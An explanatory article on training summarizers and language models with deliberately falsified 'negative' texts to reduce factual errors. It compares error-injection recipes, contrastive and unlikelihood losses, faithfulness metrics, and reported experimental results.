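# Training language models on factual errors to improve factuality and faithful summarization

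## What are factual-error negatives, and what are they meant to teach?

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. A summary may credit the wrong person with a decision, or an answer may give a date that no document contains. One family of methods tries to reduce such errors by training a model on pairs of texts, one correct and one containing a factual error. Researchers call the erroneous text the negative. In preference training, where a model learns to rate one response above another, they also call it the rejected response.

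Here is an invented news passage of the kind that a summarizer works from:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. Councillor Dana Reeve proposed the closure after engineers put the cost of repairs at £400,000. Councillor Owen Pike voted against it. The pool opened in 1974.

A correct summary, also invented, would be "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the Harwick pool over the cost of repairs." Three invented false versions could serve as its negatives:

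- with a swapped name: "Councillor Owen Pike proposed closing the Harwick pool over the cost of repairs."
- with a changed relation: "Councillor Dana Reeve opposed closing the Harwick pool over the cost of repairs."
- with an added detail: "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the Harwick pool over the cost of repairs and a fall in visitors."

Nothing in the grammar or tone of the four sentences marks the false ones, and a reader who had not seen the passage could not pick out the correct one.

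### Why correct text is not enough

Summarizers usually learn only from correct text, in the form of articles paired with reference summaries. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss (the number that training reduces) depends only on the probability the model gave to the reference token. If the reference summary contains "Councillor Dana", the loss at "Dana" is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "Owen" or on "Tuesday". Raising the probability of "Dana" lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, since the total is always one, but no term in the loss specifically penalizes "Owen" as the false continuation that a reader would believe.

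Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed this effect when they fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies from a dataset of human preferences. The probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ specifically in their facts, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how large the effect is for factual errors.

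Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested wrong answers to factual questions. They first trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on the correct answers to 6,615 grade-school science questions. Accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions rose from 60 to 66 percent. The correct answers became more likely, but the plausible wrong ones hardly became less likely. They then trained a separate copy on wrong answers only and scored each option by how much more likely it was under the first copy than under the second. Accuracy reached 81 percent. Training on plausible wrong answers helped more than training on answers borrowed from other questions. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain much science, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. Their setup only chooses among given answers and does not write text, so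 we can only guess what the result implies for a model that writes summaries.

Flawless training text would not remove the problem either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under their assumptions, a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or not. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any further training. This result fits the reasoning behind negatives, which train a model to judge whether statements are valid. It also suggests a limit, because birthdays follow no pattern, so learning that one person's date is wrong does not help a model judge another's. A summarizer is better placed because the passage contains the information it needs to judge each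 sentence.

### Faithful text and factual text

Faithfulness means that a text agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality means that it agrees with facts about the world. If a reporter writes that the Harwick pool opened in 1974 when it actually opened in 1976, the summary "The pool opened in 1974" is faithful to the article but not factual.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives a real example of the reverse. A BBC article mentioned "Mr Juncker", and a summary by the model BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither appeared in the article. BART had supplied them from its parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights without a source document.

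Researchers disagree about whether training should discourage such additions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) accept them when they are true and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus. This matters when building training pairs, because a negative whose only fault is a true but unsupported detail encourages the model to stick to the source and leave out useful background.

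Unsupported additions are common, and the share that are true depends on how one counts them. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73 and 79 percent of each system's summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90 percent of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in BART's summaries of BBC articles. They found that 15.5 percent were absent from the source but true, and 14.8 percent were absent and either false or unverifiable. The results probably differ partly because Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged each summary as a whole, so one false name made it false regardless of how many additions were correct, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. BART was also newer and stronger than the systems Maynez and colleagues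 tested.

The same annotators found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of the reference summaries, which BBC journalists had written as opening sentences for their own articles. A model that imitates those references is regularly trained to add unsupported content. So the "correct" text in a training pair may be factual without being faithful to the source.

### Kinds of error

Maynez and colleagues divide unfaithful content by where it comes from. Intrinsic errors contradict or garble the source, such as the swapped name and changed relation in the Harwick example. Extrinsic errors add information the source does not support, such as the fall in visitors. The added information can still be true, as Juncker's title is.

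Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey, use a finer scheme, which they take from earlier work on summaries. Its main categories look like this when applied to the Harwick passage:

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | Reeve opposed the closure. |
| Entity | The person or thing in a main role | Pike proposed the closure. |
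| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The council voted in 1974 to close the pool. |
| Co-reference | What a pronoun refers to | Pike voted against the closure. He had proposed it. |
| Discourse link | The order or connection of events | Engineers costed the repairs after Reeve proposed the closure. |
| Extrinsic | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | The pool had been losing visitors. |

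These differ in how closely a model must read the passage to reject them. A model could reject the sentence about visitors just because the word "visitors" is missing from the passage. Every word in "Pike proposed the closure" appears in the passage, so to reject it on the evidence, a model has to work out who did what.

Many papers use "hallucination" for both unfaithful and false text, and "extrinsic" has acquired another meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies "extrinsic" to text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the answer is out of date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) keeps the older, source-based meaning. That meaning is more useful for summaries because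 there is always a document to check against.

### Where negatives come from

An injected error is a factual error deliberately added to a correct text using a rule or a language model. All the false Harwick sentences are injected errors. A sampled error is one that a model made without being told to, and that a checker or a person then found. Text is on-policy if it was generated by the model being trained, rather than by another model, a person or a rule.

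In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) created negative examples for training summarizers in two ways. They changed facts in correct summaries, such as replacing "Flintshire" with "Bettisfield" in a sentence about a starving owl found in Flintshire. They also had summarizers write summaries of the training articles, and kept as negatives those where the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. They used low probability as a sign of error instead of checking the facts, so some of these negatives may have been correct.

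When an error is injected, whoever makes the edit knows where the error is, as long as the edit really did make the text false. Sampling produces mistakes that a model actually makes, but their location is less certain.

### What the training compares

Cao and Wang's version of contrastive learning compares summaries by the similarity of their vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the model's internal states. Every article has at least two correct summaries, the reference and a paraphrase that Cao and Wang obtain by translating the reference into German and back. The loss falls when the vectors of correct summaries become more similar to each other relative to their similarity to the vectors of erroneous summaries. Cao and Wang add this loss to the ordinary one so that the model keeps learning to write. Other contrastive methods separate scores, such as the probability of each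 text, rather than vectors.

The preference loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) compares how likely the model is to write the chosen and rejected texts given the same prompt, measuring each probability against a frozen reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between these two relative probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that both probabilities can therefore fall during training, in which case the model may shift toward texts outside the pair.

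Neither loss requires the model to check a text against the source passage. The passage is part of the input, but the model can lower the loss by using anything that separates the correct texts from the negatives, whether that is a conflict with the passage or a slightly odd choice of name.

### How researchers measure success

The traditional automatic measure for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. It barely penalizes factual errors like these, since the sentence crediting Pike shares 11 of its 13 words with the correct one. Researchers therefore use other methods to check the summary against the source.

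An entailment check uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that the summary follows from the passage. In a question-answering check, one program generates questions from the summary and another answers them from the passage. For "Who proposed closing the pool?", the answer is Pike in the false summary but Reeve in the passage, and the mismatch counts against the summary. When Maynez and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements of faithfulness, entailment had a correlation of 0.43 and the ROUGE scores at most 0.20. Their own question-answering check had a correlation of only 0.04, which they attributed partly to poorly generated questions. Later versions are different systems and need their own validation. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, lists direct judgement by a large language model among the current methods, along with source-alignment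 models and pipelines that break a text into claims and verify each.

The usual way to check long answers is to break the text into claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which parts are supported. They instead use atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, divides the procedure into extracting the claims and then checking each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that the source supports.

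Suppose a model writes a biography that breaks down into ten claims. Wikipedia supports seven, contradicts two and does not mention one. Factual precision is 70 percent, because a claim not mentioned in Wikipedia counts as unsupported. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong film credit. The score across many prompts is the average over those the model answered. If the model had written only the seven supported claims, it would have scored 100 percent without having any more knowledge.

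Min and colleagues tested biographies of 183 people. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which uses search, scored 71.5 percent. A claim counts as supported if Wikipedia supports it, so a false claim can pass where Wikipedia is wrong.

### Reading the evidence or recognizing the edit

A model that scores better on such measures, or reliably ranks the correct text above the negative, may be relying on edit detection. This means recognizing negatives by traces of how they were made, without comparing them with the evidence. Researchers have reported such traces in HaluEval, a widely used benchmark that contains false answers generated to look plausible. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a plain measure of word similarity between the false and the reference answers reaches 0.98 on it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The measure shows how much the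 wording reveals, but it isn't a usable detector because it needs the reference answer, which a working checker would not have. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that false answers in HaluEval's question-answering and dialogue tasks overlap with the source more than faithful ones do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds patterns in answer length. HaluEval is a test set, but training negatives made by a similar process could easily have similar traces.

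In Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, even wrong answers taken from a test unrelated to the science question brought accuracy to about 70 percent, above the 66 percent from correct answers alone.

*HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that one language model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. The detectors' performance stayed largely stable when other models inserted the errors, which suggests that they were not relying on a trace peculiar to one model. One detector also caught all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews, but 20 errors is a small sample, and the detector had a false-positive rate of 22.1 percent, or about 250 false alarms.

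A trained model that prefers "Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool" to the version with Owen Pike may have compared the two sentences with the passage, or it may have detected which one was edited. One way to find out is to rewrite the passage so that Pike proposes the closure and Reeve votes against it. If the model is grounded, meaning that its output depends on the evidence, it should now prefer the sentence with Pike.

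## How are factual errors written into correct text?

How easily a model can spot an inserted error without checking the evidence depends on how the error was inserted. The earliest methods apply fixed rules. Later ones blank out part of a correct text and have a model fill it in, and the most recent prompt a large language model to write the error. All of them change the summary or answer and leave the source unchanged.

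### Rules that edit a sentence

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rules to make training data for FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a sentence agrees with an article. They used rules because paying people to label enough examples would have cost too much. They first examined summarizers' errors, which were mostly incorrect names, numbers and pronouns, and less often false negations and failures of common sense.

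Their procedure takes a random sentence from the article itself and labels it correct. It then translates the sentence into another language and back, which gives a paraphrase that also counts as correct. Four rules make false versions of both the sentence and its paraphrases:

- Entity swap: a program that recognizes names replaces one in the sentence with another from the article.
- Number swap: the same program exchanges dates and figures, so that a $12.6 million lien becomes one of $3.45 million.
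- Pronoun swap: "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".
- Negation: "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

Finally, the procedure randomly duplicates or deletes a few words in both correct and false examples, because summarizers also produce such errors. It generated 1,003,355 examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles, 50.2 percent of them false. It requires only a collection of articles, a name recognizer and a translation service.

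Many of the results are clumsy. The rule treats people, places and institutions all as names, so it can replace one kind with another. For example, it changes "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can reject without opening the article.

These swaps produce only intrinsic errors because each replacement name comes from the article. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of how well factuality metrics work, describes how to produce extrinsic errors by drawing the replacement from all the articles in the collection instead of only the one being summarized. Such a name usually contradicts the article as well as adding to it, but researchers usually call the error extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article.

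Rules cannot produce every kind of error. Kryściński and colleagues read through the cases that FactCC misjudged and found that most involved failures of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to express as a rule. Editing one sentence at a time also cannot produce an error that depends on two sentences of a summary, such as events in the wrong order or a "he" that refers to the wrong man.

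### Six false versions of one owl

Cao and Wang edit reference summaries instead of sentences from the article. They illustrate their methods with a reference summary about a short-eared owl that, according to the animal charity RSPCA, was "found emaciated in Flintshire" and "is now recuperating well".

| Recipe | What it works from | What the false version reports |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | The reference and the names in the article | An owl found emaciated in Bettisfield |
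| Refilled entity | The reference with "Flintshire" blanked out | An owl found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Refilled relation | The reference with "emaciated" and "Flintshire" blanked out | An owl found dead in London |
| Regeneration from an entity | The article, and the reference up to "Flintshire" | An owl found emaciated in Nottinghamshire and now at a wildlife centre |
| Regeneration from a relation | The article, and the reference up to "found" | An owl found in the grounds of a former coal mine and now with the RSPCA in Somerset |
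| Low-confidence output | The article only | An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

The entity swap restricts the older rule to replacements of the same type, so a place can only replace another place. It makes one negative for each name in the reference and does not need a model to generate text. Cao and Wang had annotators mark the errors in summaries by two strong models of the time, and more than 55 percent of the intrinsic errors involved a name. Extrinsic errors were more common, however, and swapping in another name from the article cannot imitate them. On BBC articles, 58.7 percent of BART's summaries contained at least one extrinsic error.

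To get extrinsic errors, they blank out a name and have BART, which has not been trained on summarization, fill the gap. BART sees the rest of the sentence but not the article, so it has to invent something. They sample three versions for each name. The relation version uses a parser, a program that finds which words depend on each other grammatically, and blanks out both words in a linked pair. Because these words need not be names, this version can change what happened as well as where.

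The drawback is that nothing constrains BART to follow the story. Cao and Wang warn that refilled summaries may drift off topic, which makes them easy for a summarizer to detect and therefore less useful for training. Their own example has a different flaw. The edit leaves the end of the sentence unchanged, so the sentence describes an owl "found dead in London" as recuperating well.

Regeneration produces errors that stay closer to the article's subject. A trained summarizer is given the article and continues the reference summary from its opening. It samples each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. Everything after the opening can change, including parts that were correct. In the Nottinghamshire version, the statement that the owl is "recuperating well" has been replaced by a stay at a wildlife centre, which may be true. A model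 trained on this pair learns to disfavor that change along with the wrong county.

Goyal and Durrett used a looser method, which *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) applies to reference summaries. A paraphrasing model produces a ranked list of rewordings, and the method takes the tenth-best and labels any new information in it as false. This assumes that errors are more common near the bottom of the list than at the top. The label can apply to a single pair of linked words, so a trainer can mark one relation as false without marking the whole sentence false.

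The last recipe in the table samples errors instead of editing them into correct text. Cao and Wang count the first token of a name or number as low-confidence if its probability was below 0.21. In one summary of a football story, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was the wrong name. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was correct even though the article didn't include his first name.

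They chose the threshold by comparing it with their annotators' labels using F1, a score that combines the share of flagged items that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged. F1 was 74 out of 100 on BBC articles but only 40 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so low confidence is a poor indicator of which summaries are false in the second collection.

### Errors written by a large language model

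Large language models can produce errors that rules cannot, such as an invented motive or consequence. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses these models to generate rejected responses for preference training of small summarizers.

In the first step of their procedure, a name recognizer extracts the names, dates and figures from a reference summary, and a language model supplies "a close but different value" for each. The model receives only the list of items, without the article or even the sentences they came from. In the second step, the open model Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases one or more sentences of the altered summary, up to all of them. This is meant to add baseless content, so that the negative example contains both intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

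The second instruction tells the model to preserve the original meaning and invites it to add "relevant details or insights that align with the original intent". It doesn't ask for anything false, so a model could follow it by adding a true detail, or none. Lakara and colleagues state that they ensure every negative contains a hallucination, but they describe no check of the finished text against the article. The first step probably makes most summaries false anyway, because replacing several names and figures rarely leaves a summary correct. If a summary has no names or figures, only the second step can introduce an error.

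TrueBrief keeps the rejected summary close to the reference in wording and style, arguing that preference training can otherwise teach a model the style of the chosen summary instead of faithfulness. But Llama rewrites only the rejected summary, so a sentence that reads like Llama's work is a sign of the rejected summary. Kryściński and colleagues, by contrast, had paraphrases among both their correct and their false examples, so being a paraphrase did not reveal a sentence's label.

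Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) control the edits more tightly in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They built HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese that tests whether language models can find errors in finished text. The same editing procedure could also supply negative examples for training.

Three kinds of edit introduce factual errors into correct text. Misattribution moves a fact from one person, place or organization to another, numerical deviation changes a figure or date, and detail invention adds something plausible that does not exist. These categories are based on measurements of which kinds of names and numbers language models most often get wrong. Error rates were high for figures and dates, and notable for people and artifacts.

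Wikipedia passages have 10, 25 or 60 percent of their entities altered, and separate instructions ask for obvious, moderate or subtle errors. In an obvious case, an Israeli electronic duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985. In a subtle case, about an old popular song, the record number changes from Victor 20-1637 to 20-1638, the chart run changes from 29 weeks to 28, and the passage gains a claim about *Variety* magazine that the original did not support. Most readers would need the original passage to notice that either number had changed.

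Three language models from different families write the edits, and a sample is kept only if all three score it highly on qualities such as validity and fluency. Using several families makes it less likely that the errors all share one model's patterns. Qiu and colleagues compared the perplexity of the edited and original passages, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. In English, it averaged 12.14 for the edited passages and 11.05 for the originals, and the gap was much smaller in Chinese. They take this as a sign that the edits leave no visibly unnatural traces. Averages this close make crude traces unlikely, but a classifier trained on many pairs could still detect regular patterns that barely affect the average.

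### When the label is wrong

A training pair is mislabeled if the edited text is still true or if the supposedly correct text was already wrong. Filters reduce the first problem but rarely remove it.

When Cao and Wang refill or regenerate a name, they keep the result only if it contains a name found in neither the article nor the reference. This removes the cases where BART puts "Flintshire" back. Their counts suggest that the filter removed many results. The entity swap, with one negative per name, gave 438,003 negatives for BBC articles, so three refills per name should have given at least 1.3 million, but they ended up with 360,795. For relations, they keep a negative only if it contains a pair of linked words found in neither the article nor the reference, and they treat synonyms as the same word.

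Both filters check that text is new, but new text can be true. If BART had filled the gap with "north Wales", the name might well have passed the filter, and the sentence would have been correct, since Flintshire is in north Wales. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case in a model's summary about three arrested fugitives. The number three did not appear in the article in any form, but a reader could work it out.

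An entity swap needs no such filter, because the replacement is always a different name, but the resulting sentence can still be true. The swap takes its replacement from the article, and Bettisfield is a village in what was historically a detached part of Flintshire. If the article mentioned Bettisfield because someone found the owl there, the first "false" version in the table is true. Two forms of one person's name raise the same problem, since a rule that compares only spelling will treat "Ban Ki-moon" and "Mr Ban" as different people.

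A more direct filter would be an entailment check that discards any edited text the article still supports. The checkers available when researchers wrote these rules were too weak. Kryściński and colleagues tested a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, on sentences that summarizers had written. Its accuracy was 51.5 percent with correct and false sentences weighted equally, barely better than guessing. FactCC reached 74.2 percent, which would still let many wrong labels through. Chen and colleagues also found that MNLI models could not reliably choose between summaries that differed by only a few words, and an injected error usually changes only a few words.

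HaluCheck uses its panel of three language models instead of an entailment classifier, and the results look much better. In a manual check of 100 samples from each language's text section, every sample had the right overall label, and 98.2 percent of individual edits were valid in English and 97.7 percent in Chinese. The checkers knew where the edits were, so they only had to confirm labels, which is easier than finding errors unaided. The same check gave lower figures for HaluCheck's other section, which edits records of software agents using tools over several steps. In that section, 92.2 percent of English edits and 84.1 percent of Chinese edits were valid.

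Filtering the edits cannot fix a faulty reference, and most of the annotated BBC references were faulty. Chen and colleagues analyzed those annotations further and found unsupported names in 35.9 percent of the references and unsupported numbers in 18.2 percent. They therefore built pairs only from references whose names and numbers all appear in the article.

Unsupported additions of any kind affected 73.1 percent of references. Even if no reference had both an unsupported name and an unsupported number, at least 19 percent must have had some other kind of addition, which the remedy would miss. It would also discard a reference that correctly says "three fugitives" when the article describes the fugitives without stating how many there are.

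If a reference summary already contains an error, a swap can correct it, which leaves the corrected version labelled as wrong and the original labelled as correct. Chen and colleagues use the same operation to repair summaries. BART had written that Ban Ki-moon won his second term as UN Secretary-General in 2007, a date that was not in the article. Replacing it with 21 June 2011, which was in the article, corrected the summary.

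In a sample of 95 BART summaries changed this way, annotators judged 59.5 percent faithful, up from 23.8 percent before the change. A trained ranker had picked the best replacement for each summary, so random swaps would do worse. Still, if the summary with 2007 had been a reference, the swap would have produced a correct text that was labelled as the negative example.

FactCC avoids bad references by starting from a sentence in the article, which the article necessarily supports. But the untouched sentence appears in the article almost word for word, so a classifier could score well on those examples by looking for copied strings. The back-translated sentences make this shortcut less reliable because they are correct without being copies.

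### One sentence through four recipes

The invented Harwick passage from earlier supports the summary "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool after engineers put repairs at £400,000." The false versions below are also invented, but each follows a real recipe.

| Recipe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| FactCC's number swap | Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool after engineers put repairs at 1974. |
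| Same-type entity swap | Councillor Owen Pike proposed closing the pool after engineers put repairs at £400,000. |
| Refilled entity | Councillor John Smith proposed closing the pool after engineers put repairs at £400,000. |
| TrueBrief's two steps | Councillor Diana Reeves put forward a plan to close the pool after engineers estimated repairs at £450,000, reflecting wider pressure on the town's budget. |

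FactCC's version is the easiest to reject because its rule groups years with sums of money, so it gives the cost of repairs as the year 1974.

The name and figure in TrueBrief's version look plausible, and a reader who saw only that sentence might accept it. But it is longer than the original and ends with a comment on what the event reflects. If most of the rejected summaries in a training set end this way, a model can learn to avoid such endings without checking any facts.

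A reader without the passage could not tell that the name John Smith is wrong. A model trained on thousands of names filled in by BART might do better, because BART chooses names without seeing the article and may favor common ones. With the passage, the error is easy to detect because the name does not appear in it.

The sentence with Owen Pike is the hardest of the four, although the method for making it is nearly the simplest. It has the same length and style as the original, and both names occur in the passage. A model might still learn to prefer whichever person an article mentions first, here Reeve. Otherwise, it has to work out from the passage who proposed the closure.

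## Did contrastive training make summarizers more faithful?

In the main experiments with contrastive training, from 2021 to 2023, people who compared the summaries usually found fewer factual errors after the training. The improvements were mostly modest, and automatic metrics often gave different estimates of their size. Researchers ran these experiments on summarizers such as BART and PEGASUS, which have a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than current large language models.

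### How the loss works

Cao and Wang give the summarizer an article and run each summary, correct or false, through the decoder, the part of the model that generates text. They average the decoder's final vectors over all the tokens in the summary and pass the average through a small neural network to get one vector per summary. The similarity of two summaries is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

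With two correct summaries *a* and *b* of one article, and negatives *n*, the contrastive loss is:

> −log [ exp(sim(a, b)/τ) ÷ ( exp(sim(a, b)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(a, n)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity matter, and Cao and Wang set it to 1.

Suppose *a* is the Harwick summary with Dana Reeve, *b* is its paraphrase, and there are five negatives. If *a* has a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to each negative, the fraction in brackets is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If training reduces the 0.8 similarities to 0, the fraction rises to 0.33 and the loss falls to 1.11.

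The full training loss is the cross-entropy on the reference summary plus λ times the contrastive loss, with λ also set to 1. The contrastive loss changes the decoder's vectors, so it affects word choice only indirectly, and the small network can do some of the separating itself. Still, removing that network lowered most scores and produced more repetitive and nonsensical text.

The formula requires two correct summaries of the same article, but some articles had only one because Cao and Wang discarded back-translated paraphrases that introduced a new name or altered a quotation. They kept 182,114 paraphrases for the 204,045 training articles in XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, but only 91,468 for the 287,227 in CNN/DailyMail. The contrastive term may therefore have applied to less than a third of the CNN/DailyMail articles.

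Unlikelihood training, the main alternative, lowers the probability of the negative directly. It adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each token in the negative, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11.

Most tokens in a negative example are correct, but they are penalized too. In "Councillor Owen Pike proposed closing the Harwick pool", the penalty applies to "Councillor" as well as the incorrect "Owen". The penalty is probably larger for "Councillor", because the model has good reason to expect that word. Meanwhile, cross-entropy raises the probability of the same word in the same position.

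### How often the summarizers were wrong

Cao and Wang's error annotation covered 600 summaries, written by BART and PEGASUS for 150 articles from each dataset. The two annotators searched Wikipedia for anything in a summary that the article did not support. If Wikipedia confirmed it, they labelled it world knowledge instead of an error.

On XSum, 44.0 percent of PEGASUS's summaries contained at least one extrinsic error, compared with 58.7 percent of BART's. PEGASUS was newer and had been trained on more text, which may explain much of the difference. Annotators often disagreed about which words were wrong. Their agreement was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

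These labels also allowed a test of the metrics. Cao and Wang's main metric was QuestEval, a question-answering check that also tests whether the summary can answer questions drawn from the article. Its score therefore falls when a summary omits content as well as when it adds errors. Its correlation with the share of erroneous tokens was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail. The correlations for FactCC, the classifier trained on rule-based errors, were −0.02 and −0.13. QuestEval tracked errors more closely, but a correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in error rates.

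### Results by type of negative

The table gives QuestEval scores for BART after contrastive and unlikelihood training on the same negatives. With ordinary training, BART scored 33.09 on XSum and 50.94 on CNN/DailyMail.

| Negatives | XSum, contrastive | XSum, unlikelihood | CNN/DailyMail, contrastive | CNN/DailyMail, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | not tested | 50.99 | not tested |
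| FactCC's rules | 33.15 | 32.93 | 51.02 | 50.60 |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 32.90 | 51.05 | 49.77 |
| Refilled entity | 33.32 | 33.21 | 50.98 | 51.01 |
| Refilled relation | 33.35 | 33.18 | 51.03 | 51.00 |
| Regeneration from an entity | 33.15 | 32.41 | 51.04 | 50.97 |
| Regeneration from a relation | 33.22 | 30.86 | 50.96 | 50.97 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 32.01 | 51.05 | 50.82 |

Every contrastive score is higher than the score from ordinary training, but the largest gain is 0.26 points on XSum and 0.11 on CNN/DailyMail. Only three of the XSum gains and none of the CNN/DailyMail gains are significant by Cao and Wang's strict test (p < 0.005). PEGASUS gained more, up to 0.71 points on XSum and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail.

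The differences between types of negative are even smaller. Refilled relations and low-confidence outputs tie for first on XSum with BART, 0.05 points above simple entity swaps. No human judges compared the types with each other, so this ranking is based almost entirely on QuestEval. On CNN/DailyMail, adding entity swaps to the low-confidence outputs raised the score slightly, from 51.05 to 51.32.

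Contrastive training beat unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS. Its main advantage was more stable results. With PEGASUS and refilled relations, the two methods scored almost the same. With low-confidence outputs, however, unlikelihood training cut PEGASUS's score on XSum to 31.66, below the 32.50 from ordinary training, and ROUGE-L fell from 39.07 to 34.03. Unlikelihood training penalizes every token, which may be particularly harmful with low-confidence outputs because they are complete summaries and much of their text may be right.

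Cao and Wang also tried to improve faithfulness without negative examples. Correcting finished summaries with a separate model barely changed their QuestEval scores. On XSum, fine-tuning BART only on examples whose references passed an error check lowered QuestEval to 32.25 and ROUGE-L from 37.14 to 30.35.

In Cao and Wang's reranking method, BART generated several summaries and FactCC was used to choose one. The FactCC score on XSum rose from 23.92 to 38.45, as we would expect when the same classifier both chose and scored the summaries. The QuestEval score fell slightly, and Cao and Wang found that FactCC sometimes favored summaries with peculiar words.

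### What human judges saw

For 100 articles from each dataset, three judges compared summaries from models trained contrastively with summaries from models trained the ordinary way. The table shows the percentage of contrastive summaries they rated more or less faithful, and the rest were ties.

| Method, all with BART | XSum: more faithful | XSum: less faithful | CNN/DailyMail: more faithful | CNN/DailyMail: less faithful |
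|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking with FactCC | 23.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Unlikelihood, refilled entities | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| Contrastive, other articles' summaries | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence outputs | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

The judges' preferences are stronger evidence for contrastive training than the small QuestEval gains. On XSum, they preferred summaries from the model trained with low-confidence negatives more than four times as often as the ordinary ones. They also preferred reranked summaries by a wide margin, although QuestEval had scored reranking below ordinary training.

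On CNN/DailyMail, summaries of other articles worked as well as low-confidence outputs as negative examples, even though they are poor imitations of factual errors because a model can reject them by topic alone. Much of the benefit on that dataset may therefore come from contrastive training in general rather than from learning to avoid factual errors. On XSum, the low-confidence outputs did better, so the kind of negative example probably mattered there.

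The judges rated the low-confidence model's summaries more informative than ordinary ones 15.7 percent of the time on CNN/DailyMail, and less informative 8.7 percent of the time. On XSum, they rated them more informative 8.7 percent of the time and less informative 13.0 percent. The model's XSum summaries also contained slightly less world knowledge, so the training discouraged some true additions along with the false ones.

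Two of Cao and Wang's examples show contrastive training correcting one error and removing another. After ordinary training, BART wrote that the golfers Camilo Villegas and Kevin Streelman had both hit a hole-in-one, though the article credits only Villegas. After contrastive training, it correctly wrote that Villegas hit one on the eighth hole. In a story about Tesco selling its American shops, ordinary training produced a summary with a false price of about 150 million, and contrastive training produced one with no price. The judges found that contrastive models replaced errors with correct information more often than reranking or unlikelihood training did.

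### Repairing the summary instead of the summarizer

The swap-and-rank repair by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, uses negatives to train a separate ranker and leaves the summarizer unchanged. The ranker is a BART model trained on correct references and swapped versions of them. Its loss includes a term that is zero only when the correct version scores higher than the false one by a set margin. When repairing a summary, the ranker can also keep the original.

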